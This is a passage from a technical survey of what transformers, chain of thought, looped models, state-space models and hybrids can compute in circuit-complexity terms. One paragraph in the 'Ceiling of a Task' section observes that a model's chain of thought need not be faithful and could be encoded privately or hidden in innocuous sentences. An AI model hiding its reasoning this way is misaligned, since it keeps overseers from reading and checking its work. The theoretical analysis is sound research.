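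The counting argument fails if one simple procedure must produce the weights for all input lengths, since few such procedures exist. For this case, Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers with volume proportional to log n and no filler tokens still cannot solve some problems in AC0 or TC0. The conjecture assumes that no single polynomial bounds the size of the circuits needed for the whole class.

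### More parallel work, but no more steps

The content of filler tokens is known in advance, so the model processes them in the same pass as the input, through the same layers. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives a depth of about 2,400 for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,000 on an input of 1,000 tokens. Adding a million filler tokens raises the depth only to about 2,720, whereas adding another 32 layers would double the original depth.

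Filler tokens cannot replace layers in general, even for problems in AC0. London and Kanade prove that for every number of layers, there is a larger number with which constant-precision transformers can solve strictly more problems, even when both the shallower and deeper models may use polynomially many filler tokens. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. It builds on Johan Håstad's theorem that AC0 circuits of depth ℓ + 1 can compute functions that polynomial-size circuits of depth ℓ cannot.

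Models also have to learn to use the extra positions. London and Kanade report that Sachin Goyal and colleagues improved results on language and mathematics questions by pretraining a model with up to 50 filler tokens before each answer. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced existing models' reasoning with dots at test time, the models did worse. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman found in 2024 that filler tokens can help on simple mathematical tasks, but according to London and Kanade, the gains appeared only when the training data included labels for intermediate results that a model can compute in parallel.

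London and Kanade found something similar when they trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of 20 to 300 bits. No model did better than chance at any length when the only label was the final answer, so they added labels for intermediate results. With these labels, a masked model without filler tokens fell to chance by 100 bits. An unmasked model stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and a masked model with n filler tokens did better still.

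They suggest that the mask creates a bottleneck because, without filler tokens, only the last token can attend to the whole input. Every filler token can also attend to all of it. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the filler tokens, because the models also had different labels. The model with filler tokens learned to report at those tokens whether the input contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on, while the masked model without them had to learn the parity of every initial segment.

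### Training data

The containment in TC0 holds for every setting of the weights, and training only selects a setting. More data can therefore change which function the model computes, but that function will still be in TC0. This holds for any training method, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Chakrabarti and colleagues reason similarly about precision, writing that no training or fine-tuning can recover what their one-layer model loses with a single bit.

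Let f be a function outside TC0, and let f_θ be the function that the model computes with weights θ. Then:

for every θ there is an input x with f_θ(x) ≠ f(x).

The input x depends on the weights, so the theorem doesn't show that any single input makes all models fail. A developer can train a model until it correctly answers an input it once got wrong, but other errors will remain. There must be infinitely many errors, because a circuit could otherwise store a finite list of corrections.

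If developers train new, wider models for longer inputs, the weights come from data and gradient descent, and a machine with logarithmic memory may be unable to compute them. The width theorem then no longer places these models in uniform TC0, but they remain in non-uniform TC0. The claim that they fail on the A5 problem therefore needs the slightly stronger assumption that non-uniform TC0 circuits cannot solve it either.

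Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compose lists of permutations from S5, with fresh examples at every training step, so a lack of data could hardly explain a failure. When the models did not generate intermediate steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers, even though they had received the partial products as additional labels during training. This result agrees with the theory but does not follow from it, because the lists had limited length.

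### What data can still achieve

A fixed number of layers can be enough for quite long inputs. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal construct transformers for regular languages, which are the languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They include the lists of A5 elements whose product leaves everything in place. For inputs of up to n tokens, the construction needs

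4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5

layers. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 80 layers for 262,144. The paper's introduction gives higher figures of 107 and 440,000, which leave out the rounding. Memorising answers would achieve far less, because a table with a trillion rows covers only lists of up to six elements of A5. If training finds a solution like the one Merrill and Sabharwal describe, an 80-layer model could track such a list through a long document in a single pass.

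The paper's construction for graph connectivity needs 18 + 2⌈log2 n⌉ layers for n vertices, so 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices and 80 layers for about two billion. But it also needs n³ filler tokens, which is about two million for 128 vertices and about 10^28 for two billion. The paper calls the limits at 80 layers practically unbounded, which is reasonable for strings but not for graphs.

Training data can also give a model shortcuts that work on common inputs. If nearly every A5 list in the data contains at most three elements other than the identity, more data can bring the measured accuracy close to 100%, although the model still fails on lists with many such elements. Uniformly random lists probably offer no such shortcut. The benefit of more data therefore depends on which inputs the model receives, and a test drawn from the same source as the training data may not reveal the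 failures.

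## How generated tokens extend what a transformer computes

The tokens that a language model generates before its answer form its chain of thought. Each forward pass still stays within TC0, but every pass now depends on the ones before it. Kolaitis and Sengupta write F(w) for the token that a model produces on the text w, and define the text after i passes by

F^0(w) = w

F^i(w) = F^(i−1)(w) · F(F^(i−1)(w)),

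where the dot joins the new token to the end of the text.

Each generated token feeds a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so the next pass can use it from layer 1 onwards. A 32-layer model that generates 1,000 tokens before its answer can therefore run 1,001 × 32 = 32,032 layers in sequence. Filler tokens don't lengthen this sequence.

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers holds 64,000 bits.

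### A chain for the A5 problem

A transformer can solve the A5 word problem by recording the running product. In this example, move P rotates the objects in places 1, 2 and 3, and move Q rotates those in places 3, 4 and 5. The vocabulary needs one token for each of the 60 arrangements that A5 can make from ABCDE. For the list P, Q, Q, P, P, Q, the passes are as follows.

| Pass | Current arrangement | Next move | Token written |
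|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | P | CABDE |
| 2 | CABDE | Q | CAEBD |
| 3 | CAEBD | Q | CADEB |
| 4 | CADEB | P | DCAEB |
| 5 | DCAEB | P | ADCEB |
| 6 | ADCEB | Q | ADBCE |

Each forward pass looks up one entry in a 60 × 60 table, however long the list is, and the last generated token is the answer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that the same approach works for every regular language. For an input of n tokens, the transformer needs to generate only n + 1 tokens. It writes one for the state of the language's finite automaton after each input token, and a final one to accept or reject the input.

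The harder part of the construction is finding the right move, since pass 5 has to retrieve the fifth input token. Attention computes averages, so a position can work out a count x only as a fraction x/i, and the denominator i differs from position to position. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call a layer-norm hash. From x/i and 1/i they form the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and divide it by its length, which cancels i. The dot product of the hashes of two counts q and k is

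(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 only if q = k. For 3 and 4 it is 0.997. For 1,000 and 1,001 it falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10^(−13), but the proof uses saturated attention, which ignores every score below the highest, however small the gap.

### Why a few tokens add little

If the chain has at most about log n tokens, the whole computation stays within TC0. Li and colleagues prove this with a circuit that tries all possible chains in parallel. For each candidate chain, the circuit separately checks whether the model would have produced each token given the input and the candidate's earlier tokens. Exactly one candidate passes every check, and the circuit outputs that candidate's answer. With two possible tokens and a chain of length 2·log2 n, there are n² candidates, or about a million for n = 1,024. A chain of n tokens would have 2^n candidates, which is too many for a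 circuit of polynomial size.

The argument works because a circuit can check all the steps of a chain in parallel, even when they must be written one after another. In the A5 example, it can compare each token with the token before it and the corresponding move.

Merrill and Sabharwal give a weaker bound, that short chains can solve only problems in the class L. They suggest that such chains might solve the hardest problems in L, but the enumeration argument rules this out unless TC0 equals L.

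About 4·log2 n layers are enough to solve the A5 problem, but log n generated tokens are not, if TC0 differs from NC1. Each layer outputs n vectors to the next, so all pairs of neighbouring moves can be combined at once, whereas each forward pass outputs only one token to the next pass.

### One token per gate

Li and colleagues prove that, by generating T tokens, a transformer of constant depth, constant precision and width proportional to log n can compute anything that a circuit with T gates computes. The transformer writes the value of one gate per pass, after the values of that gate's inputs.

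Their example has the inputs x1 and x2 and computes x2 AND NOT x1. The position vectors store the circuit:

| Position | Content of the token | Instruction for the next gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | None, as x2 is an input |
| 2 | x2 | NOT of position 1 |
| 3 | NOT x1 | AND of positions 2 and 3 |
| 4 | The answer | None |

If x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, the first pass reads the instruction at position 2, retrieves the 0 from position 1 and writes a 1. The next pass retrieves the 1s at positions 2 and 3 and writes a 1. The width must grow with log n because each instruction identifies two gates by number.

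The number of tokens this takes depends on the circuit's size, not its depth. For eight bits, a chain of XORs and a tree of XORs differ in depth, but both have 28 gates, so both need 28 tokens. Writing the running parity instead takes only eight tokens.

A wider model can do more with each token. Li and colleagues find that a model with polynomial width and log precision that generates T tokens has the same power, up to a constant factor, as a circuit with T + 1 gates, where each gate may compute any function in TC0. They also prove that for every fixed k, a model that generates n^k tokens can solve strictly more problems with polynomial width than with width proportional to log n.

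Because the position vectors contain the circuit, each input length has its own model. If these models generate polynomially many tokens, they can solve every problem that non-uniform families of polynomial-size circuits can solve, including some undecidable languages.

### Simulating a Turing machine

Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this problem by using a single set of weights for all input lengths. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine and writes one token per machine step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves. The model never writes out the whole tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol under the head from these tokens.

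Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the first three tokens record these steps:

| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | b | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | c | −1 |

To carry out step 4, the model first adds up the head's moves so far to calculate its position, which is cell 1. It then uses the layer-norm hash to find the most recent step at that cell. That was step 2, which wrote b, so the cell contains b. If the head had never visited the cell, the cell would be blank. The feedforward network then uses the state and the symbol to look up the machine's next step.

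A Turing machine can also simulate the transformer. Each pass compares the current position with all earlier ones, so T tokens take time proportional to n² + T², apart from logarithmic factors. Alternatively, the machine can store only the generated tokens and recompute everything else, which takes memory proportional to T + log n. Together, the simulations give these limits:

| Tokens before the answer | Enough for | Cannot solve problems that need more than |
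|---|---|---|
| n | Every regular language | About n² time, or memory proportional to n |
| n² | Connectivity in directed graphs | About n⁴ time, or memory proportional to n² |
| Any polynomial in n | Every problem in P | Polynomial time |

Transformers that generate polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They add that running that many forward passes would probably be intractable with a large model. The method for directed connectivity could take on the order of 100 million tokens on a graph described in 10,000.

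The construction needs two changes to the standard design. Attention at a position must exclude the position itself, and each layer must be able to rescale a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole. The upper bounds hold with or without these changes.

### From constructed weights to trained ones

These simulations show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. Difficulties in training can also make a chain useful for problems inside TC0. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2024 result by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin about average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For ten bits, the average sensitivity of AND is about 0.02 because most flips leave the answer unchanged, while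 that of parity is 10 because every flip changes it.

Hahn and Rofin showed that when a function's sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can compute it only with weights so finely tuned that a small disturbance causes large errors. Training on long inputs rarely finds such weights. Generating the running parity one step at a time replaces the one sensitive function with many steps that each depend on two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit.

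### How many tokens are necessary

Amiri and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought. Like Hahn's proof for unique hard attention, their proofs don't depend on an unproven conjecture and work for any choice of feedforward network.

For parity, the chain's length must be proportional to the number of bits, N. AND, like parity, depends on every bit, yet one head can compute it without a chain, so dependence on every bit does not alone make such a chain necessary.

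The proof extends Hahn's method, which fixes a small share of the input bits so that every vector depends on at most a constant number c of the remaining bits. Fixing at most c·H·L more bits for each generated token, where H is the number of heads and L the number of layers, then determines the whole chain and therefore the answer. If the chain were much shorter than N, many bits would still be free, and the fixed answer would not match the parity for some of their values.

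For regular languages, there is nothing between no chain and a long one. If the language is in AC0, these transformers need no chain, and otherwise the chain must have a length proportional to N. Amiri and colleagues also treat three further tasks:

| Task | Necessary length | Length of a known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Middle bit of the product of two N-digit numbers | N | N log N |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
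| Reachability in a graph with V points and E links | E log V | E log V |

All entries omit constant factors. The known chain for multiplication uses the fast Fourier transform. For two 1,000-bit numbers, N log2 N is about 10,000, while long multiplication takes on the order of a million steps.

These are worst-case bounds, and they depend on hard attention, since a softmax transformer can compute parity without a chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another kind of transformer could learn to solve any of these tasks with a chain much shorter than the input.

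For softmax attention and log precision, *Ceiling of a Task* conjectures that the A5 problem needs at least on the order of n/log n tokens. This seems too strong if the width may be polynomial. A table of the products of all lists of log2 n elements has 60^(log2 n) rows, which is about n^5.9. With two rounds of lookups in this table, a single pass can multiply (log2 n)² elements. The chain then only needs to record every (log2 n)²-th product, which takes about n/(log2 n)² tokens, fewer than the conjectured minimum. This objection doesn't apply to the weaker conjecture that no chain of n^0.99 tokens is enough.

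### One long chain against many short ones

Developers can also use computation to generate many separate chains and take a majority vote over their answers. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) compares the two approaches on a graph problem. The graph has two unconnected parts, and the model must decide which of two points, t1 or t2, is in the same part as a starting point s.

One chain of polynomial length solves the problem by exploring the graph step by step. But a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length has an accuracy of at most 1/2 plus an amount that vanishes as the graph grows, unless TC0 contains L. A circuit can run all the short chains in parallel and count the votes with a majority gate, so the vote stays within TC0.

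This rules out only polynomially many votes. To get an exponential gap, Mirtaheri and colleagues replace the transformer with a simpler model that starts at s and can look up only the neighbours of points it has already found. Each part of the graph is a row of d segments. Every segment has a short route of l links and a long one of 2l, and nothing at a junction indicates which route is shorter.

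For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a method that asks (1 + δ)·2ld questions and succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−dδ²/2). Any method that asks at most (1 − δ)·1.5ld questions succeeds with probability at most

1/2 + e^(−0.75·dδ²).

A shorter search has to guess well at unusually many junctions, and the chance of doing so shrinks exponentially with d. The table uses l = 10 and δ = 0.3. Its last column shows how many short searches a vote must combine to be right two times in three, if each search reaches the upper limit.

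| Segments | Questions in the long search | Its success rate | Questions in a short search | Short searches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,600 | At least 98.9% | 1,050 | About 34,000 |
| 200 | 5,200 | At least 99.98% | 2,100 | About 25 billion |

Even the short searches use more questions than the shortest path has links (1,000 for 100 segments). But the exponential gap depends on Mirtaheri and colleagues' assumption that a chain of thought explores a graph in roughly this way. They call their reasons for this assumption heuristic, so the gap is not a theorem about transformers. A real transformer may follow several links in one pass.

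### What holds for every trained model

The constructions above concern the best possible weights. *Ceiling of a Task* instead proves three theorems about any transformer, regardless of its training. All three rely on the fact that a constant number of passes still amounts to a shallow circuit. A transformer limited to a constant number of passes therefore cannot exceed the task's ceiling, which is the best average accuracy of shallow circuits.

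The Necessity theorem shows that a model's accuracy is at most the ceiling when an experimenter replaces its finished chain with something that does not depend on that chain, such as filler tokens or the question repeated. This is because the passes that wrote the original chain no longer affect the answer, which now comes from a shallow replacement procedure and a single pass. On long, uniformly random A5 lists, the ceiling is 1/60, which is chance, so all accuracy above chance depends on what the chain contained. The theorem does not cover a replacement that took many sequential steps to produce, such as a chain from another model.

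The Depth theorem concerns attempts to write a similar chain with a shallow procedure. Let η be the total variation distance between the imitated and the real chains, averaged over inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of chains, so it is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 if the two never produce the same chain. Then

accuracy − ceiling ≤ η.

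Replacing a model's chains with a shallow imitation changes its accuracy by at most η, and the Necessity theorem limits the accuracy after the replacement. So if a model is right on 95% of long random A5 lists, every shallow imitation of its chains has an η of at least about 0.93.

This measure of distance is so strict that an imitation that always omits one word of the model's usual opening phrase has an η of 1, even if the rest is identical. A high η for one imitation therefore means little, but the theorem is informative because it covers all of them. The theorem does not imply that every token is hard to produce. *Ceiling of a Task* shows that the bound still holds without the parts of a chain that a shallow procedure can derive from the rest.

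According to the Locality theorem, some shallow circuit can compute the answer from the input and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does. This follows almost directly from the TC0 bound, because the model's last pass is such a circuit. But the chain need not state the answer. On an A5 list, a 32-layer model with suitable weights could stop writing dozens of moves before the end of the list and compute the rest in its last pass.

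For tasks with a ceiling of 1, none of the theorems implies that the chain matters, and the ceiling of most everyday tasks is unknown. Even for the A5 problem, the ceiling of 1/60 applies only beyond some length that the theorems do not specify. An 80-layer transformer with suitable weights can handle very long lists in one pass, so if a model of that depth falls to chance on a list of 16 elements when its chain is removed, the cause is what it has learned rather than a limit of constant depth.

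The theorems require the serial work to go through the chain, but they do not require the chain to be readable, or faithful in the sense of giving the model's real reasons. The proofs use only the fact that each pass is shallow, not what the tokens mean, so they also apply to models that pass vectors instead of tokens from one pass to the next. A model could replace the names of the 60 arrangements with a private code, or hide them in sentences about the weather. A human reader might then be unable to follow the chain, but erasing it would have the same effect as erasing a readable one.

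Rearranging a chain is a less reliable test than erasing it. *Ceiling of a Task* describes two transformers that write the same chain for the A5 problem, the n running products followed by 2n + 1 copies of the answer. The first outputs the most frequent token, so shuffling the chain does not change its answer. The second checks whether each token follows from the one before and gives a fixed answer if any does not, so its accuracy after a shuffle falls to about 1/60. It fails only because its last pass does not use the answer, which the shuffled chain still contains.

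## How repeated layers and recurrence extend what a transformer computes

Generating about log n tokens leaves a transformer within TC0, but running about log n layers takes it further, if TC0 differs from NC1. The extra layers need no extra weights. A looped transformer, which some papers call a universal transformer, applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and the number of repetitions can grow with the input. With s layers before the block, r layers inside it and t layers after it, R repetitions give a depth of

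s + r·R + t.

Recurrent networks obtain additional steps in another way, by passing a stored state from each token to the next.

### Combining neighbours in pairs

Combining neighbours in pairs works for every regular language, not just for lists of A5 moves. Each token acts as a function that maps each state of the language's finite automaton to its next state.

For example, take the strings of a's and b's that contain aa. The automaton starts in state 0, is in state 1 after a single a, and stays in state 2 once it has read aa. Three digits describe each function, namely the states it reaches from 0, 1 and 2. The token a is then 122 and b is 002. For the string babaabba, combining neighbours gives:

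| Round | Functions |
|---|---|
| Start | 002, 122, 002, 122, 122, 002, 002, 122 |
| 1 | 112, 112, 022, 112 |
| 2 | 112, 122 |
| 3 | 222 |

The last function leads to state 2 from every state, so the string contains aa. Neither half contains aa on its own, but the function 112 records that the first half ends in an a, and 122 records that the second half begins with one.

Only 27 functions map three states to three states, so a vector can store any of them, and a feedforward network can look up the combination of any two. Combining adjacent functions in pairs takes ⌈log2 n⌉ rounds for a string of n tokens. This works for any associative operation, meaning one where the grouping does not affect the result.

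A transformer must also work out which positions combine in each round. In the example, positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 act in the first round, 4 and 8 in the second, and 8 in the third, so each position must test whether its number is a multiple of 2, 4 or 8. Merrill and Sabharwal show that seven layers can divide small integers. To divide 7 by 4, position 7 first finds the nearest earlier multiple of 4, which is position 4, and copies its quotient, 1. It then counts the positions up to itself with the same quotient, leaving out the first. These are positions 5, 6 and 7, so the remainder is 3.

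Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so when a transformer repeats a block of layers, results from one repetition would interfere with the next. The block therefore has to erase them by adding their negatives.

The complete construction recognises any regular language with a single set of weights for all input lengths and a depth of

8⌈log2 n⌉ + 9.

If every layer has its own weights, the weights can encode the round number, and 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. Neither formula depends on the number of states, which affects only the width.

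### Doubling the length of paths

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer for connectivity decides whether a graph has a path from one given vertex to another, and the links may have directions. It has 17 layers before the loop, two inside it and one after it. The input states for each pair of vertices whether a link exists, then adds n³ filler tokens, one for every triple (i, k, j). Each repetition has two steps:

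1. The filler token for (i, k, j) checks whether the model has already found paths from i to k and from k to j.
2. The position for the pair (i, j) averages the results of all filler tokens that start at i and end at j. If the average is above zero, there is a path.

Suppose a graph has five vertices and the links 1→4, 4→2, 2→5 and 5→3.

| Repetitions | Longest path covered | Newly connected pairs |
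|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 link | 1→4, 4→2, 2→5, 5→3 |
| 1 | 2 links | 1→2, 4→5, 2→3 |
| 2 | 4 links | 1→5, 4→3, 1→3 |

The first repetition finds 1→2 and 2→3, so the filler token for (1, 2, 3) can join them into a path from 1 to 3 in the second. In general, ⌈log2 n⌉ repetitions cover every path, which gives a depth of 18 + 2⌈log2 n⌉. Some of the attention heads are unmasked, unlike those in nearly all current language models.

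### How far a fixed depth reaches

Each formula also gives the largest input that a given number of layers can handle.

| Layers | Regular languages, separate weights | Regular languages, looped block | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 tokens | 4 tokens | 128 vertices |
| 48 | 1,024 tokens | 16 tokens | 32,768 vertices |
| 80 | 262,144 tokens | 256 tokens | 2,147,483,648 vertices |

Because of these figures, the TC0 bound implies much less about real models on problems such as A5. With separate weights, 73 layers are enough to follow any automaton through 128,000 tokens, and 85 are enough for a million.

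But a language model cannot devote all its layers to this one task. The construction receives one token per move, while a model reading a story must first identify which words describe a move. Small models trained on clean A5 lists show a roughly logarithmic relation between length and depth.

For connectivity, the filler tokens are the tighter limit, since a context of a million tokens has room for at most 99 vertices.

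### The looped hierarchy

TC^d is the class of problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits can solve with depth proportional to (log n)^d. Svete and colleagues prove that, for every d ≥ 1, looped transformers with about (log n)^d repetitions, polynomially many filler tokens and growing precision solve exactly the problems in TC^d. With constant precision and enough width to label every position, they solve exactly the problems in AC^d, the corresponding class for circuits without majority gates.

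The upper bound follows from stacking the constant-depth circuits for the repetitions.

The proof of the lower bound has the transformer evaluate a circuit level by level. The transformer must first work out which circuit corresponds to its input, which a machine with logarithmic memory can do. Simulating that machine means following a path through its polynomially many configurations, and path doubling does this in about log n repetitions.

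Svete and colleagues note that transformers whose layers each have their own weights can solve the same classes of problems, provided that a machine with logarithmic memory can produce all the weights. Looping therefore saves parameters but adds no computational power beyond what the extra depth provides.

For a million tokens, log2 n is about 20 and its square is about 400. Together, the classes TC^d make up NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth at most a fixed power of log n. If NC does not equal P, P-complete problems lie outside NC, so no number of repetitions bounded by a fixed power of log n is enough for circuit evaluation or Horn satisfiability. Deciding whether a fixed context-free grammar generates a string is in AC^1, so about log n repetitions suffice, but the problem is P-complete if the grammar is part of the input.

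The TC0 bound is therefore more informative about P-complete problems than about A5. Adding four layers doubles the input length a transformer can handle for A5. For a P-complete problem, no fixed number of added layers is enough for every doubling, assuming that NC differs from P and the width stays polynomial in the input length.

### Hidden vectors instead of tokens

In latent thought, a model feeds hidden vectors back into itself instead of generating tokens and then reading them. A looped transformer does this at every position at once. Coconut (chain of continuous thought) uses the last position's hidden vector as the next input, in place of a generated token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares both designs with ordinary chain of thought.

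A chain of thought evaluates a circuit one gate at a time, but latent thought can evaluate all the gates on a level at once, so its number of iterations depends on the circuit's depth and not on its size. Coconut needs a very wide vector to do this because a single vector must hold the values of many gates.

Xu and Sato prove that latent thought with (log n)^k iterations and polynomial width solves exactly the problems in TC^k, if precision is logarithmic and each input length may have its own model. A chain of (log n)^k tokens solves only problems in TC^(k−1), because a constant-depth circuit can reproduce each segment of log n tokens, and a stack of (log n)^(k−1) such circuits can reproduce the whole chain. If TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, latent thought is strictly more powerful for the same number of steps.

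However, one repetition of a looped transformer takes more computation than generating one token. On 1,000 tokens, the repetition recomputes all 1,000 positions, while generating a token computes only one new position. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take a similar amount of time, because during generation the processors are mostly idle, waiting for stored values to arrive from memory.

They also trained looped transformers and chain-of-thought models on four tasks:

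| Task | Repetitions | Accuracy | Tokens in chain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of 64 group elements | 6 | 100% | 32 | 100% |
| Graph connectivity | 8 | 99.0% | 64 | 100% |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 4 | 99.4% | 64 | 82.5% |
| Edit distance between two strings | 8 | 90.7% | 64 | 94.8% |

On the group problem, accuracy was 0.8% with four repetitions and 100% with six. Six is log2 64, which fits the pairing method. The comparison supports the theory only loosely, because the chains imitated sequential algorithms and better intermediate steps might have shortened them. Xu and Sato found Coconut harder to train and left it out of the experiments.

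In Xu and Sato's analysis, generated tokens have one advantage over latent thought because the model can choose them at random. This helps with approximate counting, such as estimating how many inputs make a logical formula true. The formula (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND NOT x4) is true for 7 of its 16 possible inputs. With hundreds of variables, exact counting is impractical, but randomised algorithms can estimate the number closely. A chain of thought can run such an algorithm, whereas latent thought, as they define it, is deterministic until it outputs a token.

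The proof assumes that some counting problems have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. This assumption is doubtful because most complexity theorists expect efficient randomised algorithms to have efficient deterministic counterparts. Also, the advantage comes from the randomness rather than the tokens, since a looped transformer given random bits as extra input could run the same algorithm.

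### Recurrence from token to token

A classical recurrent neural network (RNN) reads the tokens x_1, x_2, … in order and updates a state vector:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t).

The function f is nonlinear. For example, it might multiply the vectors by matrices, add the results and set negative entries to zero. Each state depends on the one before, so a single layer performs n sequential steps on n tokens, and the TC0 proof for transformers does not apply. One layer can simulate any finite automaton by storing the automaton's current state, so it can solve the A5 problem for inputs of any length.

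Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that a one-layer RNN with log precision can also solve a problem that is complete for L. The input is a list of links sorted by starting vertex, with at most one link leaving each vertex. To follow the links from a given start, the network has to store only its current vertex. If the start is 1 and the links are 1→3, 2→5, 3→4 and 4→6, the current vertex after each successive link is 3, 3, 4 and 6. With polynomially many bits, a single number can hold a stack of symbols, which lets a one-layer RNN solve P-complete problems.

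This power makes the network slow to train on long texts. With two-input gates, circuits for transformers need depth proportional to log n, while the best known circuits for log-precision RNNs need depth proportional to (log n)². For contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens, that means 16 to 20 steps for transformers and 256 to 400 for RNNs, ignoring constant factors. No general way to shorten the computation is known for RNNs with polynomial precision.

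### Why many state-space models remain in TC0

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba avoid this slowdown by making the update linear:

h_t = A_t·h_(t−1) + B_t·x_t.

Two linear updates in a row amount to a single linear update of the same size, so a computer can combine them in pairs, as in the automaton example. The method is unsuitable for classical RNNs because their updates are nonlinear, and combining two of them generally produces a more complicated function.

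Starting from a state of zero, three updates give

h_3 = A_3·A_2·B_1·x_1 + A_3·B_2·x_2 + B_3·x_3.

TC0 circuits can add up any number of such terms, so they only need a way to compute the products of the matrices A. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proves that they can do this for both designs. In S4, every token has the same matrix, so the circuit only has to compute powers of it. In Mamba, the matrix depends on the token but is diagonal, meaning that every entry off the diagonal is zero. Diagonal matrices can be multiplied one diagonal entry at a time, and TC0 circuits can multiply n numbers.

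These models therefore stay within TC0, even though they carry a state from token to token. Stacking a fixed number of such layers does not take them outside it, because each layer adds only constant depth. The proof uses the expanded sum and assumes that it gives the same result as the step-by-step calculation despite rounding.

Diagonal matrices also commute, whereas the moves in A5 do not. Using a full matrix for each token removes this restriction. If the state is a vector of five objects, each move is a 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges the vector's entries, and one layer can track the objects indefinitely. In training experiments, a one-layer model with full matrices learned the A5 problem, as did a one-layer RNN.

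### Linear designs that go further

A full matrix for every token is expensive, so later designs use matrices with a simple structure. In DeltaNet, the matrix is

A_t = I − β·k·kᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the number β and the vector k depend on the token. For β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, this gives

A_t = [0 1; 1 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix swaps the two entries of the state, and a series of swaps can produce any rearrangement. In general, the matrix multiplies the part of the state along a unit vector k by 1 − β, which is negative only if β is greater than 1. According to Merrill and colleagues, DeltaNet with fixed precision cannot recognise parity if β stays between 0 and 1, but can if the range extends to 2. The difference between tracking a light switch and failing to do so can thus depend on the permitted range of one number.

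Merrill and colleagues place every linear RNN within PNC1, a class between NC1 and L. Its circuits have logarithmic depth and add, subtract and multiply integers, then test whether the result is positive. Four layers of DeltaNet or the similar RWKV-7 can solve one of the class's hardest problems, which is to multiply a list of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and decide whether the top left entry of the product is positive. Permutation-diagonal models, whose matrices move entries around and rescale them, reach only NC1.

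| Model with a fixed number of layers | Update of the state | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | TC0 |
| S4, Mamba | Same matrix every time, or diagonal matrices | TC0 |
| Permutation-diagonal models | Entries move and change scale | NC1 |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | Diagonal matrix plus a simple correction | PNC1 |
| Classical RNN, log precision | Nonlinear | L |
| Classical RNN, polynomial precision | Nonlinear | P |

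The models in the last four rows can solve complete problems for the classes listed. No one has proved that these classes differ, and the same is true of TC0 and NC1. Linear RNNs gain this power with a modest increase in parallel steps. Merrill and colleagues estimate that, at contexts of up to a million tokens, PNC1 takes only about three times as many parallel steps as NC1.

They also trained these models on inputs of size 1 to 100 and tested them up to size 300. All did well on the sorted graph problem at the training sizes, but only the classical RNN remained nearly perfect on larger graphs. In matrix multiplication with remainders, the RNN, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 generalised well, while the transformer and Mamba did poorly even at the training sizes. The ranking matches the theory, but constant depth alone cannot explain failures on such short inputs.

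### Mixing recurrence with full attention

A recurrent model with a fixed-size state cannot store an arbitrarily long text. As *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) explains, it therefore has trouble copying or recalling arbitrary earlier passages, which attention can look up directly. Hybrid models contain both attention and recurrent layers, so that attention can retrieve facts while the recurrent layers track changes.

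Smith, Hajishirzi and Sabharwal (2026) prove in *Olmo Hybrid* that hybrids of transformers and linear RNNs can express tasks, such as executing code, that neither architecture can express alone. They also trained a hybrid with seven billion parameters. Its design largely matches that of the transformer Olmo 3 7B, except that layers based on DeltaNet replace those whose attention covers only a limited window of tokens. The hybrid did better than Olmo 3 7B on standard evaluations and learned more efficiently as training scaled up. These results make it plausible that the added expressive power is useful, but better average scores don't show that state tracking caused the improvement.

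A theorem by Ye and colleagues seems to point the other way. It concerns L-sequential function composition, the chain of table lookups that L + 1 layers of full attention can solve at small width. A hybrid with only L − 1 layers of full attention cannot solve it, even with 2^(3L²) recurrent layers after each of them, if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L−2)),

where H is the number of heads, d the width of each head and p the precision. For L = 2, that means one layer of full attention followed by 4,096 recurrent layers. The proof needs no unproven conjecture and allows any update function, including nonlinear ones.

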